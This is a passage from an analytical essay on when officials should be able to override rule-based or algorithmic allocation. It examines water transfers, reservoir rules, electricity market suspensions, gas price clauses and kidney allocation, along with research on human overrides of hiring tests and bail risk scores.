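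Claimants have also challenged the rules themselves. In a case about the Tagus basin plan before Spain's Supreme Court, they did so indirectly, contesting the articles of the decree that set the levels, the forecast and the releases to the Tagus (Tribunal Supremo, 2019). Courts seem to have had more influence through rulings on the river's minimum flow than through rulings on the level 3 discretion. Toledodiario's *Las nuevas normas del trasvase Tajo-Segura reducen las derivaciones* lists the 2019 ruling among a series that led the government to propose smaller transfers. In *Sentencia núm. 596/2026* (2026), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by the irrigators' union to the newer basin plans.

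The proposal would leave the minister less to decide. According to MITECO (2025), level 1 would begin at 1,600 hm³, the level 2 volume would fall to 24 hm³ a month and the level 3 maximum to 11. Toledodiario reports a forecast that the reservoirs would then be at level 2 82% of the time.

Spanish law treats frequent use of the discretion as a fault in the formula. The Cátedra del Tajo UCLM-Soliss (2025), a university research chair, notes that the government may revise the formula's values by decree only to make supplies steadier and level 3 rarer. In a consultation paper, the ministry (MITECO) gave the frequency of level 3 as its reason for the 2021 amendment. This reasoning is sensible, because an exception that applies half the time suggests that the ordinary transfers are too large.

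It is hard to tell whether the amendment worked. Level 3 applied in 21 of the 30 months from August 2021, a higher share than before, and in none of the next 30. The same decree was in force throughout, so most of the improvement must have come from rain.

The formula's next revision has missed its deadline, which Gómez says was February 2024. In March 2026, her government went to court over the delay. *El adelanto electoral deja en el aire las nuevas reglas del trasvase* (Avilés Pozo, 2026) reported in October that an early election had then left the new rules unpublished.

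The decree also contains an override that needs no advance approval. It limits monthly releases from the dams down the Tagus itself, but the basin authority may exceed the limit for safety, equipment failure, floods or unforeseen environmental and health needs. The authority then has three months to send its justification to the ministry. Floods leave no time to wait for an order. Because released water can't be recovered, the later justification mainly helps to discourage misuse.

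### Rule curves and deviations

American flood-control dams have a similar exception for emergencies, but anyone who wants to store extra water has to ask first. The US Army Corps of Engineers must keep part of these reservoirs empty to catch floods. A rule curve shows how full operators may let the reservoir get on each day of the year. In California the limit is low in winter, when the big storms come, and rises in spring.

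If a storm raises the reservoir above the line, the operators release the extra water as soon as the river downstream can safely carry it. Under a traditional curve, they do this even when the forecast is dry. A written rule sets the limit, and Corps staff order the releases.

The curve is part of the dam's water control manual. A Corps district needs a "deviation" to depart from it, and manuals commonly distinguish three kinds:

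| Deviation | Typical case | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A drowning, a chemical spill or a failed gate | Staff act at once and report afterwards |
| Unplanned minor | Bridge work downstream that needs lower flows for a few hours or days | The division, which is the regional office above the district |
| Planned | Storing extra water for a season | The division, after the district has analysed flood risk, alternatives and likely effects |

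A planned deviation in effect depends on a convincing application rather than a threshold like Spain's level 3, so it can cover needs that the manual's writers did not foresee. But somebody has to prepare the application, and a storm can pass before the analysis is ready.

Deviations matter more when a manual is old, because the rivers, the towns below the dam and the quality of weather forecasts may have changed since engineers drew the curve. In 2016, Corps policy called for a review of its manuals at least every ten years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that year that the Corps did not document all its reviews, and recommended guidance on what counts as a review and how to record it.

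The old curves may have been right despite this finding, but without a record, an outsider can't tell whether a district examined a curve and found it sound or never examined it.

### Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, on a branch of the Russian River, had a 1959 manual that the Corps revised in 1986. A large storm in December 2012 raised the water into the space the manual reserved for floods. The Corps followed the manual and released about 25,000 acre-feet (31 hm³). The following year was exceptionally dry, and the reservoir fell very low.

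With hindsight the release was a serious mistake, but the operators in 2012 could not know what 2013 would bring. If another large storm had arrived a week later, people living downstream would have needed the empty space. Better use of forecasts could help because operators only need enough warning of a storm to make room for it, not a prediction of the whole year's rain.

From 2014, a group led by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the local water agency, Sonoma Water, tested that idea. Under "forecast-informed reservoir operations", the operators keep some water above the normal winter limit while the forecast is dry, and release it when a storm approaches. The Corps approved planned deviations for the winters of 2018–19 and 2019–20. These deviations allowed the operators to store up to 11,650 acre-feet above the normal limit of 68,400, an increase of 17%.

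In the dry winter of 2019–20, the deviation left the reservoir with about 11,000 acre-feet (14 hm³) more water than the old curve would have allowed, an increase of roughly a fifth. In 2021 the Corps approved a five-year deviation.

The first winter with the new power came about six years after the release, too late for the drought that had prompted the change. But once the Corps had approved a deviation for the season, the operators could respond to a new forecast within days. The slow analysis of flood risk was done before the storm, whereas African Risk Capacity did much of its checking of spending plans after a drought.

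Results from one reservoir can't show whether the method would work elsewhere. The method needs forecasts that are good enough for the local storms and outlets large enough to empty the extra space in time. A dam that needs ten days to make room gains little from a forecast that is reliable for only three.

### The first flush in California's Delta

In the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, the storm itself triggered the restriction on pumping. The federal Central Valley Project and California's State Water Project pump water from the Delta to farms and cities further south. Strong pumping can make two of the Delta's channels, Old River and Middle River, flow backwards and draw fish towards the pumps.

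A federal operating plan from 2019 included a "first flush" rule to protect the delta smelt, a small endangered fish. The rule applied in December and January, once the three-day average flow at Freeport, on the Sacramento River, reached about 25,000 cubic feet per second and the three-day average muddiness there reached 50 units. The operators then had to pump less for 14 days so that the backward flow averaged no more than 2,000 cubic feet per second. A formula set the restriction, and staff at the two projects carried it out.

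Storms met both conditions in January 2023, and the cut lasted from the 3rd to the 16th. Rivers were flooding after three years of drought. Farm districts and their representatives in Congress objected that the projects were letting water run to the sea when there was plenty to capture.

Supporters of the cut argue on ecological grounds that it came at exactly the right time. Adult smelt move upstream to spawn when the first muddy water of winter arrives, and heavy pumping can pull both the mud and the fish towards the southern Delta. Environmental groups such as San Francisco Baykeeper also argue that high winter flows benefit other fish and the bay. On this view, the drought made the flows more valuable to fish as well as to farmers.

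People disagree about whether January 2023 needed intervention at all, so counting it as a missed trigger would mean taking a side. The evidence on the benefit is thin because surveys have caught so few delta smelt in recent years that biologists can hardly measure how many fish a particular cut saves. The low numbers weaken the case that the cut worked, but they also make each remaining fish more important.

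The 2019 plan had a clause that let the operators pump harder to capture storm water, but it didn't apply while the first-flush cut was in force. The cut could end early for biological reasons, such as signs that the smelt had begun to spawn, but not because the rivers were unusually high. The operators therefore couldn't use this override during the first big storm of the winter, when they most wanted it.

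Changing the plan would have meant going back to the federal wildlife agencies, which is hard to do in 14 days. The state acted faster on a separate rule. On 13 February 2023, the two projects asked the State Water Resources Control Board to relax a requirement for flow through the Delta, and the board agreed on 21 February. The board can relax conditions in the projects' water rights, but not the federal protections behind the January cut.

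The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the Central Valley Project, adopted a new operating plan in December 2024 and changed it in December 2025 to allow more pumping. The State Water Project also needs a permit under California's endangered species law, so the federal change doesn't by itself allow the state to pump more.

### Trigger, holder and speed

| Case | Trigger for the override | Holder | Speed |
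|---|---|---|---|
| Tagus–Segura, level 3 | Storage between 400 hm³ and a monthly limit | Minister, who has delegated the power to a secretary of state | Within the month, typically by the 17th |
| Lake Mendocino | A successful application for a planned deviation | Corps division approves, and operators then act on forecasts | About six years to the first winter deviation, then days |
| Delta first flush | Biological signs only, with no exception for high flows | Project operators, within the federal plan | No practical route within the 14 days |

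The Spanish arrangement would not have suited Lake Mendocino or the Delta without changes. A minister's decision by the middle of the month is soon enough for a canal with monthly volumes, but a flood can develop in two days. A storage threshold would not have identified the problem at the Delta pumps, where people disagreed about the water's value to fish rather than its quantity.

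## When can officials depart from the rule in energy systems?

An electricity grid leaves even less time for a decision than a flood does, because supply has to match demand every second. Many countries leave most of this work to market software. In eastern Australia, power stations offer electricity at various prices, and every five minutes a program picks the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the network. Suppose three stations each offer 100 megawatts (MW), at $50, $90 and $400 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If customers need 150 MW, the program uses the first two and pays both of them $90, the price of the most expensive offer it needed. If customers need 210 MW, the price rises to $400. Most households never see these prices and keep using power, so in a shortage the price can climb all the way to the cap that lawmakers set. Lawmakers also add emergency powers for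 times when prices alone can't prevent blackouts.

### A price cap that drove supply away

By June 2022, eastern Australia was short of both fuel and working power stations. Coal deliveries had fallen behind, and gas had reached $30 to $50 a gigajoule. By 14 June, about 6.6 gigawatts (GW) of large plant was out of service, a fifth of the highest winter demand. These figures come from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO)'s review of its own handling of what followed, *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022).

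The first safeguard was the cumulative price threshold, a limit on the sum of a region's wholesale prices over the past seven days. In 2021–22 it was $1,359,100. A week has 2,016 five-minute intervals, so a region reached the threshold at an average price of about $674. An "administered price cap" then limited the price there to $300. The cap applied automatically, so it was not an override.

The cap protected buyers from a long run of high prices, but it did not adjust for fuel costs. A station that burns 10 gigajoules of gas per MWh spends $400 on fuel when gas is $40 a gigajoule, so it loses $100 on every MWh it sells at $300. Its owner could claim compensation, but had to buy the fuel first. Owners with little coal or diesel left had another reason not to generate, because they might need the fuel the next day.

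Generators began to withdraw offers on 10 June, when Queensland was getting close to the threshold.

| June 2022 | Event | Capacity the operator ordered to be available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reserves run short in Queensland | 260 MW |
| 12 | Queensland passes the threshold and the $300 cap begins there | 260 MW |
| 13 | New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria pass it too | 3,544 MW |
| 14 | Shortages spread | 4,668 MW (AEMO also gives 4,868) |
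| 15 | Operator suspends the market in all five regions just after 2 pm | 4,945 MW |
| 23 | Normal pricing returns at 4 am | None |
| 24 | Suspension ends at 2 pm | None |

The cap also made the shortage worse in two other ways. Factories and other large users had been cutting back in response to high prices, by about 630 MW in New South Wales and Victoria on the evening of 10 June, and the cap weakened their incentive to do so. Tasmania stayed below the threshold and had no cap, so power sent through Basslink, the undersea cable to Victoria, could cost more in Tasmania than it earned on the mainland. The cable's operator stopped exports on 14 June.

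AEMO's override for shortages was the power to direct a station to make capacity available. It used this power quickly on 10 June, when a shortage that nobody had forecast appeared just after 6 pm and the first directions applied from about 6.45. According to AEMO, without directions and other emergency measures, the forecast shortfall would at times have reached about a third of the winter peak.

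The software could handle only a few directions at a time, so staff worked out largely by hand which stations should run and entered the results as constraints. These constraints began to conflict, and the program often found no solution that satisfied all of them. Staff normally have to resolve such conflicts by hand in one or two intervals a year, but they faced about 200 such intervals in those three days.

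The cap was also hard to end. The rules used uncapped prices to decide when a region could leave it. While directions were in force, these were "what-if" prices, estimates of what prices would have been without the directions. Because so many generators had withdrawn, the what-if price in New South Wales hit the market's absolute maximum of $15,100 in 56% of intervals between the start of the first cap and the suspension. Queensland's seven-day sum passed $9.7 million, about seven times the threshold. The cap could end only when that sum fell, but it was deterring the offers that would have lowered the sum.

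### "Impossible to operate"

The operator's second override was to suspend the market and replace its prices with a schedule published in advance. Under AEMC's *National Electricity Rules* (2021), which the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) maintains, AEMO could do this in a region only if the power system had collapsed, if a state government had ordered it after declaring an emergency, or if it had become "impossible to operate the spot market in accordance with the provisions of the Rules". The rules also said that AEMO must not suspend the market solely because:

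- prices have reached the maximum
- prices have reached the minimum
- AEMO has issued a direction
- AEMO has intervened in the market in some other way.

AEMO's *Guide to Market Suspension in the NEM* still gives the same three grounds for suspension.

The prohibitions have a sensible purpose. High prices are meant to attract supply, and few people would build a power station for a market that the operator could switch off whenever prices were high. But the prohibitions also rule out the most visible signs of trouble as grounds for switching off the market. In June 2022, those signs were extreme prices and thousands of megawatts of directions.

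The word "solely" allowed AEMO to count prices and directions as part of the evidence, and it did. Its reasons for suspending the market included the withdrawn offers, the number of directions, the intervals that the software could not solve and the lack of any prospect of the cap ending.

Once AEMO decided to suspend the market, the procedure took almost no time. Under its operating procedure, *Market Suspension and Systems Failure* (2023), the shift manager has the power to suspend. On 15 June, AEMO issued the notice at 2.01 pm and the suspension took effect in the interval ending at 2.05. In the notice, which appears in WattClarity's *AEMO publishes ‘Declaration of Market Suspension’* (2022), AEMO gave as its ground that it was impossible to operate the market under the rules. The response factor was therefore close to one, and any delay came from the trigger.

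AEMO might have been able to suspend the market sooner, on 13 June, because the procedure's test for when the market is "impossible" to operate may already have been met. The test is met when staff have to run at least 20% of a region's predicted load by manual instruction, although AEMO may reach the same conclusion below that level. Directed capacity in Queensland and New South Wales came to 3,544 MW on 13 June and 4,160 MW on 14 June, or about 24% and 28% of their combined average load that month.

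The comparison is rough, though, because the daily totals can count a station twice if it received two directions. AEMO also notes that the software was still carrying out many directions without a manual instruction. With the evidence this uncertain, a careful lawyer could have defended waiting.

The procedure seems designed mainly for computer failures. The 2023 edition allows a market suspension 30 minutes after the dispatch software crashes if nobody expects a repair within another 10 minutes. It has no such timetable for a market that gets harder to run over several days.

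The calculation that finally failed also had little effect on what people paid, because on the mainland the cap would have held prices down whatever the software calculated. AEMO still had to calculate uncapped prices because the rules required them for the seven-day sum. If the software had kept finding solutions, a severe shortage without a blackout might not have met the condition.

### What the wait cost

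No customer lost power involuntarily, so the overrides achieved their main purpose. But the grid was at risk while the market was still running. On the morning of 13 June, flows between Queensland and New South Wales stayed above the secure limit for about an hour, which left the system vulnerable to the failure of a large power station or line. The link between Victoria and New South Wales exceeded its limit twice on the morning of 15 June. Suspending the market did not remove the danger. On 17 June, a shortage of available generation caused the grid's frequency to fall unusually low.

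AEMC later awarded generators $35.7 million for losses under the $300 cap. AEMO's *NEM suspension costs lower than expected* reports further claims of $98.4 million for the suspension period and $16 million for directions. It puts the cost of emergency reserves, such as paying large users to switch off, at $79.9 million. Most of these costs fall on electricity retailers, according to AEMO's *June 2022 NEM Events* (2023), and retailers can be expected to pass them on to customers.

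The late trigger accounts for only part of the amount, and that part can only be estimated. Fuel was expensive regardless of who ordered the stations to run, and three of the four times that AEMO used emergency reserves came after the suspension.

One way to estimate the effect of an earlier suspension is to use the seven-day sum of prices. The suspension schedule limited prices to $300, and a week at $300 adds up to $604,800, less than half the threshold. Suspension therefore guaranteed that the cap would end in every region once the extreme prices were more than a week old. The last of those prices dropped out of the sum on the afternoon of 22 June, and the cap ended at the close of that trading day, at 4 am on 23 June. Suspension a day earlier should have ended the cap a day earlier.

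The capped days before the suspension cost about $12 million each in compensation, and the suspended days about $13 million each in claims, so each day of waiting cost roughly $12 million to $13 million, plus directions and reserves. This estimate assumes that the market could have restarted sooner, which is doubtful because about 2,500 MW of broken or idle plant returned to service during the suspension. Without that capacity, an earlier restart might have triggered the cap again.

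Suspending early also has a drawback. On 13 June, generators held back 1 to 3 GW that they could technically have supplied. On 21 June, in the middle of the suspension, they held back 6 to 11 GW. The suspension solved the software's problem, but its price schedule paid generators no more than the cap had, so AEMO still had to order stations to run. The increase in withheld power is a fair argument for a strict trigger, but it also suggests that the $300 cap did more harm than the delay in suspending the market. In July 2022, the energy company Alinta asked the AEMC to double the cap.

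### Europe's rising price limit

When prices were high, Australia's rule lowered the price cap, while the European Union rule in force in 2022 raised the maximum price.

Power exchanges in most of Europe run a joint auction each day for every hour of the next day. Their software matches offers and bids across borders, up to a common maximum price. The maximum is mainly a technical limit on bids. If power is so scarce that buyers would pay more than the limit, many will bid exactly the limit, and the software can no longer use price to choose between them. A rule that raises the limit after high prices keeps it from restricting bids, without a political argument each time.

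*Harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC* (2022), an announcement from the exchange EPEX SPOT, sets out the rule. If the price exceeded 60% of the maximum for a single hour in a single price zone, the maximum rose by €1,000 per MWh in every zone five weeks later.

The first price spike of 2022 came in France, where prices for two hours in the auction for 4 April reached €2,720 and €2,990, according to ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. The maximum price was then €3,000, and any price above €1,800 was enough to trigger an increase, so the limit rose to €4,000. On 17 August, prices in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia reached the new limit for one hour, and the exchanges announced that it would rise to €5,000 from 20 September.

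This time officials objected. Agence Europe's *ACER wants to review methodology for automatically increasing maximum electricity price* reported that ACER had called on 2 September for the rule to be revised. A week later, ministers at an emergency energy meeting called for the automatic increase to be suspended immediately. On 13 September, after ACER and the European Commission had confirmed the change of plan, the exchanges said the limit would stay at €4,000, according to EPEX SPOT's *No changes in harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC from 20 September* (2022).

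That was an override, but it depended on political agreement between governments, the regulators' agency, the Commission and the exchanges, whereas AEMO needed only a shift manager and a legal condition. Agreement took four weeks from the Baltic spike, and it came in time only because the rule delayed the increase in the limit by five weeks.

Officials then changed the rule so that they would need to intervene less often. ACER had urged the exchanges to propose amendments, received them in September and gave the review high priority. ACER's *Decision No 01/2023* (2023) adopted the new version. It has applied since 10 January 2023, according to *SDAC Harmonized Maximum and Minimum Clearing Price (HMMCP) Methodology Update*, a notice from the Irish exchange SEMOpx.

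| | Rule in 2022 | Rule since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High prices needed | In one hour of one day | On at least 2 days out of 30 |
| Size of each increase | €1,000 | €500 |
| Delay before it applies | 5 weeks | 28 days |
| Can another spike during the delay trigger a further increase? | Yes | No |
| Can the maximum come down again? | No | No |

*IN FORCE* (2023), a page from the exchanges' joint NEMO Committee, lists this as the current rule. Under this rule, neither the French nor the Baltic spike would have been enough by itself, since each involved only one day.

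The new rule is triggered less easily than the old one, but it too can only raise the price limit. A high limit costs buyers nothing on days when offers stay well below it, so the shorter delay before an increase takes effect could matter more than the inability to lower the limit. If an effort like the one in 2022 again took four weeks, it would finish at about the time the new limit took effect.

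### Germany's unused price clause

The German clause concerned prices in gas contracts and involved no software, but it shows what can happen when an official must make a finding to trigger a clause.

In 2022, companies that had bought Russian gas under long-term contracts had to replace missing deliveries at much higher prices. They had already promised their own customers gas at fixed prices, so they lost money on each replacement. If a big importer went bankrupt, the local utilities it supplied would have to buy expensive gas too, and some of them might also fail. BDEW (2022), a guide from the German energy industry association, explains that section 24 of the Energy Security Act was meant to prevent this cascade by letting suppliers along the chain raise their prices despite their contracts.

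The section let suppliers raise prices only if two conditions were met. The government had to have declared at least the alert level of its gas emergency plan, which it did in June 2022. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, then had to find that gas imports to Germany had fallen considerably. Without that finding, suppliers could not use the section, however much gas had stopped flowing.

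The regulator had not made that finding by 8 August, when the government adopted a levy to deal with the same problem. Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/2985*, the parliamentary paper on the levy, still presented section 24 as the main alternative. The regulator does not appear to have made the finding later either.

The likely reason is that the extra cost could have fallen only on the affected importers' customers. Suppose two importers each supply a million households, and one has to spend an extra €600 million on replacement gas. Under section 24, its customers could face €600 each and the other importer's customers nothing, whereas a levy on all two million households would cost each €300. A single finding would also have given suppliers across the country the right to raise prices, possibly within days, and officials could not have limited that right to the companies in the worst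 trouble.

Doing nothing was also risky. The parliamentary paper warns that if importers became insolvent, the cheaper gas they still had under contract would probably be lost, so customers who escaped a price increase might have ended up paying more.

The levy used section 26 of the same Act, which had a looser trigger. According to an analysis by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2022), the regulator's finding was enough for section 26 but not necessary, because the government could also act when imports were about to fall considerably. The government could therefore intervene without the announcement that would have opened section 24.

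The government dropped the levy shortly before it was due to start in October and used public money to support the importers instead.

The regulator could have made the finding under section 24, and the evidence for a fall in imports was hardly in doubt, so it would be too simple to call the section practically unusable. Officials did not want the effects of using this power, and they found another way to help. The suppliers lost control because their right to raise prices depended on a finding that they could not make themselves.

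### Thermostats in Colorado

In the Colorado case, households held the override. Xcel Energy, a regulated utility, gave customers bill credits for letting it adjust their smart thermostats on hot days to reduce air-conditioning load. A customer who got too warm could normally change the setting back. At the end of August 2022, Xcel declared an energy emergency, and about 22,000 customers could not change their settings, according to news reports at the time.

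The right to override therefore applied only when there was no emergency. Shortages tend to come on the hottest afternoons, when air conditioners run hardest and people most want to turn them up, so a customer could have had the right all summer except when they needed it most.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose the utility adjusts 22,000 thermostats on ten days in a summer. On nine of those days, 5% of customers want to opt out, and the override lets them. The tenth day is an emergency, and half of customers want to opt out but the override is unavailable. The override is available on 90% of the days, but it meets only 9,900 of the 20,900 requests, or 47%.

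The utility uses the lock to stop customers from opting out just as the grid needs them to use less power. If 22,000 homes each cut their demand by one kilowatt, they save 22 MW, but if 40% opt out, 8.8 MW of that is lost. The operator might then have to cut off other customers, about 2,900 homes if each uses three kilowatts. A few warm hours for people who volunteered and received a credit can seem fairer than that, and Xcel defended the lock partly by pointing out that the programme was voluntary.

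The argument is weaker for a customer with heart disease or a newborn baby, for whom a hot house can be dangerous. A complete lock treats that household the same as one that would merely like to be cooler. If only 1% of the 22,000 customers had a medical reason to opt out, letting them do so would have given back 220 of the 22,000 kilowatts saved. The utility would have had to identify them before the emergency, because it could hardly check medical claims from thousands of people in one afternoon.

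## Why not let officials override whenever they see fit?

Xcel's lock stopped its customers from opting out all at once. Lawmakers who let officials override only in narrow circumstances often have a similar worry, that an override anyone can use for any reason will gradually replace the rule. This nearly happened with donated kidneys in the United States. The organisations that place them hardly ever skipped people on the waiting list in 2020, but did so for more than one in five transplants by 2024. It is doubtful whether skipping people saved many kidneys from being wasted.

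### Fairness, budgets and favours

Australia's health department defended its aged care algorithm as consistent. Exceptions also hurt people who are rarely there to object. For example, an official who moves a family to the top of a housing list hears about that family's hardship but doesn't hear from the 300 families it passes.

Unfairness to the families who are passed over doesn't by itself rule out overrides, because a formula that ignores a relevant difference between families is unfair too. But it is a good reason to require officials to look at who would lose. An official who has to compare a family with the next ten on the list may still move it up.

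Cost is another reason for caution. Suppose a programme pays 100,000 people an average of $30,000 a year, or $3 billion in total. If officials raise one payment in 50 by $10,000, the cost is $20 million, less than 1% of the budget. If they raise one in four, it is $250 million. However, a small, steady number of overrides is easier to budget for than a strict trigger that goes unmet for nine years and then allows overrides for everybody at once. A limit on the total cost of overrides would protect the budget more directly than a narrow trigger, although the money might run out before late cases were decided each year.

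A narrow trigger also protects honest officials from pressure, because a minister is harder to bribe or bully when the law doesn't allow the override. Lobbyists can still try to change the formula, and one new coefficient may benefit them more than many individual favours. But their opponents can more easily notice a change to a published formula than a favour in a single case.

### The broken leg

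In a 1954 book that mostly favoured formulas, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a good reason to depart from one. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the 90% figure. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most predictions, but anyone can verify this one, and it clearly makes the trip unlikely.

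The back pay in the first section is a broken leg in this sense. A payslip proves it, the formula has no term for it, and anyone can see that the woman has not become richer.

Meehl thought such cases were uncommon, and in a later article he advised people to go against a formula only when the reason was about as clear as a broken leg. But almost every file contains something unusual. Suppose 10 cases in 1,000 have a reason that clear. An official spots 9 of them, but also mistakenly sees such a reason in a tenth of the other 990 cases. That makes 108 overrides, of which 99 are mistakes. If the official demands better proof, still spots the same 9, and is wrong in only 1% of the other cases, about half of the overrides are right.

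As with the reservoir trigger, the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Letting even the careless official override is better than a ban if a missed case does more than 11 times as much harm as a mistaken override. That is plausible if a missed case leaves someone without food for a week and a mistaken override only adds some spending, but not if a mistaken override denies someone else a kidney.

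### An override with a price

A penalty for using an override can keep it rare, even without a condition. In Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the government can override the central bank whenever it likes but incurs a penalty for doing so.

In the model, a government can make labour cheaper, and so create extra jobs for a while, by letting prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages. Workers know this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. The government can lower inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the government does, but this banker will also do too little in a severe recession.

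Lohmann therefore lets the government dismiss the banker at a cost, *c*, which could be embarrassment or lost trust. The government chooses the banker and the cost, and then people set wages. After a shock hits the economy, the banker sets policy, and the government either accepts it or dismisses the banker.

Let π be the inflation rate that the banker chooses and π_G the rate that the government would prefer after seeing the shock. With the usual assumption that losses grow with the square of the gap, the government overrides only if

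k(π − π_G)² > c

where k measures how much the government cares about the gap. It therefore tolerates any gap up to √(c/k). A banker who wants a larger gap moves just far enough to stay within that limit, because an override would lead to a rate even further from what the banker wants.

For example, let k be 1. In an ordinary year the government wants 3% inflation and the banker 2%. In a severe recession, the government wants 9% and the banker 4%. If wage expectations stay the same, the results are:

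| Cost of an override | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a severe recession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% |
| Very high | 2% | 4% |

If the government can override the central banker without penalty, it always gets its way, and workers expect this when they negotiate wages. If the penalty is very high, the banker ignores even a severe recession. A moderate penalty leaves the banker alone in ordinary years, which keeps the promise of low inflation credible, but forces the banker to respond in a severe recession. Because severe recessions are rare, the prospect of higher inflation during them adds little to the inflation workers expect.

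The government never has to use the override in this model. The override still raises inflation in the recession from 4% to 7%, because the banker gives way before the government uses it. This is the clearest example of the first section's point that an override may go unused because its existence already changes decisions.

That explanation is weaker for automated allocation. A central banker can anticipate an override and change policy, but a benefit formula pays the same amount regardless of what the minister might do. Only the people who choose the formula's data and settings can respond in advance, and they have little reason to if the conditions for an override are almost never met.

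A penalty for overriding also screens cases differently from a condition. A government will accept the penalty when the result is bad enough, whatever the cause, whereas a condition blocks the override in any disaster its drafter did not foresee. But the government in Lohmann's model both bears the penalty and benefits from the better result. In Poland, the adviser had to write the reason and risk the blame while the job seeker got the benefit, so even a ten-minute task could be enough to deter an override.

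Lawmakers may also be reluctant to adopt a rule if the penalty for overriding it is too high. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) point out in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that a stronger commitment to an exchange rate raises the penalty for departing from it, which makes policymakers hold back from strong commitments.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

Lohmann assumes that the government knows when the banker's policy is bad. Research on hiring and bail suggests that people who are free to override a recommendation often misjudge when to do so.

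Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could still hire someone whom the test had ranked below another applicant. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to go against the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. An earlier version of the paper, which covers 131 locations of the 15 firms, measures quality by how long hires stayed in the job. The test increased that time by about 15%.

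If the managers had mostly made exceptions because of useful things they learned in interviews, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. But length of stay is a narrow measure. A manager might knowingly hire a better salesperson who will leave sooner, and that choice would count as a mistake by this measure.

The bail study covers a US city where judges saw a risk score and a release recommendation for each defendant between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges could override the recommendation, but their overrides are hard to evaluate. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed quasi-experimental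 methods to estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm despite this gap.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to very salient events, although the researchers call this evidence suggestive. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, gives the number of judges as 62, so the better group has only about six people.

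Both results are a serious objection to letting officials override whenever they see fit. They are weaker evidence about water or benefits, because the job test and the risk score predict something that researchers can later measure, while an allocation rule often expresses a policy choice. When the formula pays nothing to the woman with back pay, an official has to judge whether paying her nothing is acceptable, not whether a forecast is accurate.

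The studies also average over all the overrides that people chose to make, so a lawmaker can't tell from the average whether to ban overrides or limit them with a trigger. If 10 out of 100 overrides deal with broken legs and do 20 units of good each, while the other 90 do 3 units of harm each, together they do 200 units of good and 270 of harm. A study would correctly find that these overrides make things worse. A ban would bring the net benefit to zero, but a trigger that let through only the 10 good ones would bring it to 200.

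*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a child protection hotline whose software sometimes showed staff an incorrect risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. People who are poor at improving on a working system may therefore still be useful when it makes errors.

Overrides can also increase or reduce bias. In Kentucky, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew. In Virginia, judges often didn't follow a risk tool that would have led to longer sentences for young people.

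Officials can be deterred from overriding even when the law sets no condition. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for each decision. A judge who releases someone against the computer's advice has more to explain if things go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it.

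### Kidneys that skip the list

Staff who place donated kidneys in the United States had the opposite incentive, because an override could make their organisation look better.

About 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney. An algorithm ranks the suitable patients for each donated kidney, mainly by waiting time but also by factors such as distance and whether the patient is a child. An organ procurement organisation (OPO), which collects organs in its area, offers the kidney to them in that order. Hospitals can refuse on a patient's behalf, and often do. A quarter of transplanted kidneys are first offered to at least 73 candidates, according to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*. The kidney deteriorates in cold storage while these offers are made.

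To save time, an organ procurement organization (OPO) may leave the list and offer the kidney to a hospital that it expects to accept. That hospital can then give it to any of its patients. In practice, OPOs did this when they themselves judged that the kidney would otherwise be hard to place.

This was supposed to be a rare exception. For all types of organ, *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* puts it at about 1 transplant in 45 in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. For kidneys alone, the 2024 share was 22.6%, as Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, report. Their yearly counts add up as follows:

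| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Of these, kidneys whose partner went to someone in sequence | Median place on the list at the first skip, for those with such a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 |

In 2020, OPOs typically worked through hundreds of places on the list before they stopped following it, but by 2024 they stopped after about 28. Practice also varied widely among OPOs. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* found that in 2022 and 2023 some OPOs placed no kidneys out of sequence, while others placed up to 43% that way.

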